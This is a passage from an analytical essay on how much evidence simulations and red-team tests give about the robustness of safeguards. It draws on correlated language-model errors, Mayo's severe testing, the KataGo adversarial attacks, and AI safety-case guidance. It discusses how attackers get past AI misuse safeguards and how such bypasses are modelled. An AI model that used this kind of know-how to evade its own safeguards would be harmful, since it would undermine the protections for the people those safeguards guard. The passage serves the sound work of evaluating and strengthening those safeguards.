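Suppose both studies use a framework that omits forged reports, and 15 percent of non-resistant mechanisms are vulnerable only to forgery. Each study detects 94 percent of the other non-resistant mechanisms. A non-resistant mechanism then passes one study about 20 percent of the time (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06). It passes both about 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if the studies were independent. Two passes raise the regulator's belief that the mechanism is resistant to 60 percent. Further studies in the same framework could not raise it above 62.5 percent, even if resistant mechanisms always passed.

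*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule from safety engineering that fits this example. A second piece of evidence adds most when it is surprising given the first but would be expected if the claim were true. After one pass, the regulator should expect another with probability 0.61 if the studies are independent and 0.86 if they share the omission, so a second pass adds less if they share it.

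Models can share assumptions that are hard to see. Climate scientists often compare projections from many models, but *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) points out that research groups share ideas, data and computer code, so models with different names may be near-duplicates. One analysis it reviews found that sharing a single component measurably affected how close two models' results were. The paper doesn't treat all agreement as suspect, because models should agree about processes that observations have already settled. By the same reasoning, two audit models may both use an inspection rate taken from real records, but it is a problem if both assume without evidence that nobody forges reports.

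Parker (2022), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, calls simulation results "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence that someone has collected other evidence about the world. On this view, two simulations built from the same few facts about inspectors both point to the same evidence.

Replacing one language model with another also provides less independence than it seems to. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, while picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting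 errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

These results concern questions and forecasts, not strategic behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier, changing the format of a persona had a large effect on some language models and hardly any on another. Testing several models is therefore worthwhile, but a result that holds for four of them should count for less than four independent studies.

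### Severe tests and guessed probabilities

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that probably would have found it false if it were false. In the example, strong attackers expose a bad mechanism 80 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent, so the strong attackers are the more severe test. Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, argues that Mayo's approach could significantly improve how modellers evaluate simulations. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the idea to algorithms that predict people's outcomes, using a test designed so that an algorithm without the required property will probably fail.

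Mayo doesn't think a likelihood ratio is enough, partly because it may compare a claim with only one rival. Seeing a white swan rules out the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the ratio infinitely favours the hypothesis that 90 percent are white. But the sighting hardly tests that figure against 30 or 60 percent. Similarly, a mechanism's survival of bribery is evidence against the hypothesis that it falls to bribery, but doesn't test whether it falls to forgery. The calculation above avoids this problem only if the 20 percent pass rate for bad mechanisms covers every way of being bad, including ways the simulation leaves out.

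Mayo also objects that a likelihood ratio can ignore how researchers selected the result. Suppose they try five independent versions of a simulation and publish one in which the mechanism passes. A bad mechanism passes at least one of five tests against strong attackers 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The published pass then raises belief from 20 percent to only 27 percent, not 54. A regulator can make this correction only if it knows about the other four versions.

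One objection is that the probabilities are guesses, which is also a problem for Mayo's approach. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) argues that severe testing offers no general way to calculate how likely a result is if the claim is false, and *Error and Inference* (2011) argues that severity, like its Bayesian rivals, depends on a model of what would happen if the claim were false. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety arguments, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantifying confidence and only one had a positive view.

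The objection is a good reason not to report 54 percent as a finding. But some conclusions hold even when the inputs are very rough guesses. If bad mechanisms pass a weak test between 60 and 95 percent of the time, a pass raises the regulator's belief from 20 percent to at most 28 percent. Anyone who thinks the pass should count for more has to explain why a bad mechanism would probably have failed.

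### What makes a study count for more

Researchers can make a pass more informative by making the test harder for a bad mechanism to pass, but each way of doing this has a drawback.

Researchers who fix a claim in advance can't choose a favourable one after seeing the results. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, registered predictions for 23 behavioural rules before testing them on simulated agents. For 12 of the rules, the 90 percent interval for the effect lay entirely in the predicted direction, and readers can see that the other 11 did less well. In one simulation, some predicted changes in cooperation appeared before the agents had seen what their partners did, so imitation could not have caused them. Without the prediction and the record of the agents' behaviour, researchers could easily have credited the wrong mechanism.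 But registration leaves researchers less free to pursue a better idea that occurs to them halfway through. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) also argues that registration doesn't help when researchers may deviate from their plans.

Attackers who are paid or trained to win are more likely to expose a bad mechanism than those who only have permission to attack. An adversary trained against the patched version of KataGo beat it after an earlier adversary had failed, but the training took a lot of compute. Using human attackers mostly requires money. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them large sums when they succeed, and making sure they own no shares in the developer.

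Plotting an attack's success against effort is more useful than giving a pass-or-fail verdict. The successful attack on the patched KataGo took about 100 times as much computing time as the first attack, which a verdict of "fail" would omit. Researchers have to repeat the attack at several budgets to plot this curve. The curve also ends at the largest budget they could afford, so someone has to guess what an attacker with more money could do.

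Designers can easily make a safeguard that resists the attacks they practised on, so some attackers should stay out of the design stage. The final KataGo defender, for example, beat all the earlier attackers from its own training but often lost to one trained separately. However, designers can't learn from attackers that are held back until late. Designers can also prepare for an attack as soon as they know about it, so it is new to them only the first time. Kaur therefore suggests that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access.

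Rebuilding a model in a second framework can show whether a result came from the mathematics of the first. In the media game, for instance, the collapse was permanent in the equations but not in simulations with a limited number of players. Rebuilding takes extra work, and the second model may omit an attack that the first one left out.

Testing a prediction in the field can reveal something that every model leaves out. To test the poaching model in Uganda, rangers had to spend time in low-risk areas where they expected to find little. Testing an AI safeguard in the field could have much worse consequences, because a failed test can harm the people the safeguard was supposed to protect.

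### Guidance on evaluating AI safeguards

Guidance on AI safeguards already recommends some of these features. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* concerns technical safeguards against misuse and asks developers to

1. state what the safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the attackers and the assumptions;
2. list the safeguards they will use, including those that keep the others effective over time;
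3. collect evidence, such as the results of red-teaming, and have third parties gather or assess it;
4. plan regular reassessment, since new attacks will appear;
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and preferably share the reasoning.

The first step covers much of what a robustness claim should contain. The last step is the hardest because developers have no common standard for what is sufficient. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them. It recommends shared benchmarks, and standard reports of how easily people can bypass a safeguard and what the model does when they succeed. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major form in which a company offers a model, because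 the safeguards may differ between forms.

The US standards agency NIST published a second draft of its guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025, including advice on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, encourages outside testing partly because third parties use different methods and can show whether a developer's conclusions still hold under them. That is a reason to choose outside testers who don't simply rerun the developer's tests.

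### A simulation inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

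In a safety case for the audit model, the main claim might be that developers will run the safety test, and the evidence might be a simulation in which they all do. The argument also needs a supporting claim that real developers have no profitable option that the simulation leaves out. Safety engineers call a doubt about any part of the argument a defeater, and the possibility of forged reports would be one here. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, recommends recording defeaters and basing confidence on how many have been resolved and how serious they were. The regulator could address the doubt about forged reports by measuring how many forgeries inspectors detect.

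Clymer and colleagues give a more detailed example, about an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this example as one way to connect tests of safeguards with decisions about release. A red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and a simple model converts that delay into risk. If a novice with an unprotected assistant would need 30 days to reach a certain chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another 30, the novice now needs 60 days. Fewer people will persist that long, so the expected harm falls.

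Clymer and colleagues instead simulate what happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working. Simulated novices begin their attempts at random times, and at some point a method of getting past every safeguard becomes available. With the example's settings, the risk then takes three months to exceed the permitted level. The developer has promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, which is soon enough.

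A toy model is suitable here because the argument assumes that an attack succeeds and estimates how much time is left, so the simulation doesn't need to have tried every attack. The estimate still depends on assumptions, including that the new method doesn't change how many people try to cause harm. If news of it attracted more of them, the developer would have less time. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

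Confidence in a safety case can't exceed confidence in any claim the case depends on. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a case about cyberattacks with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold. For 95 percent confidence in the whole, each part needed about 99.3 percent, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If one part were the claim that a mechanism is resistant, supported only by the pass against strong attackers in the example above, confidence in the whole could not exceed 54 percent. Several different arguments for the same claim could justify more confidence, provided they don't share a weakness.

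Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers reduced risks throughout their development, not just because the engines passed their final tests. A safety case written only to justify a finished system can become "paper safety", a formal approval of what the developer has already decided to do. If a safeguard fails in a simulation, the result is more useful while the design can still change, because the developer has time to fix the weakness before anyone depends on the safeguard.
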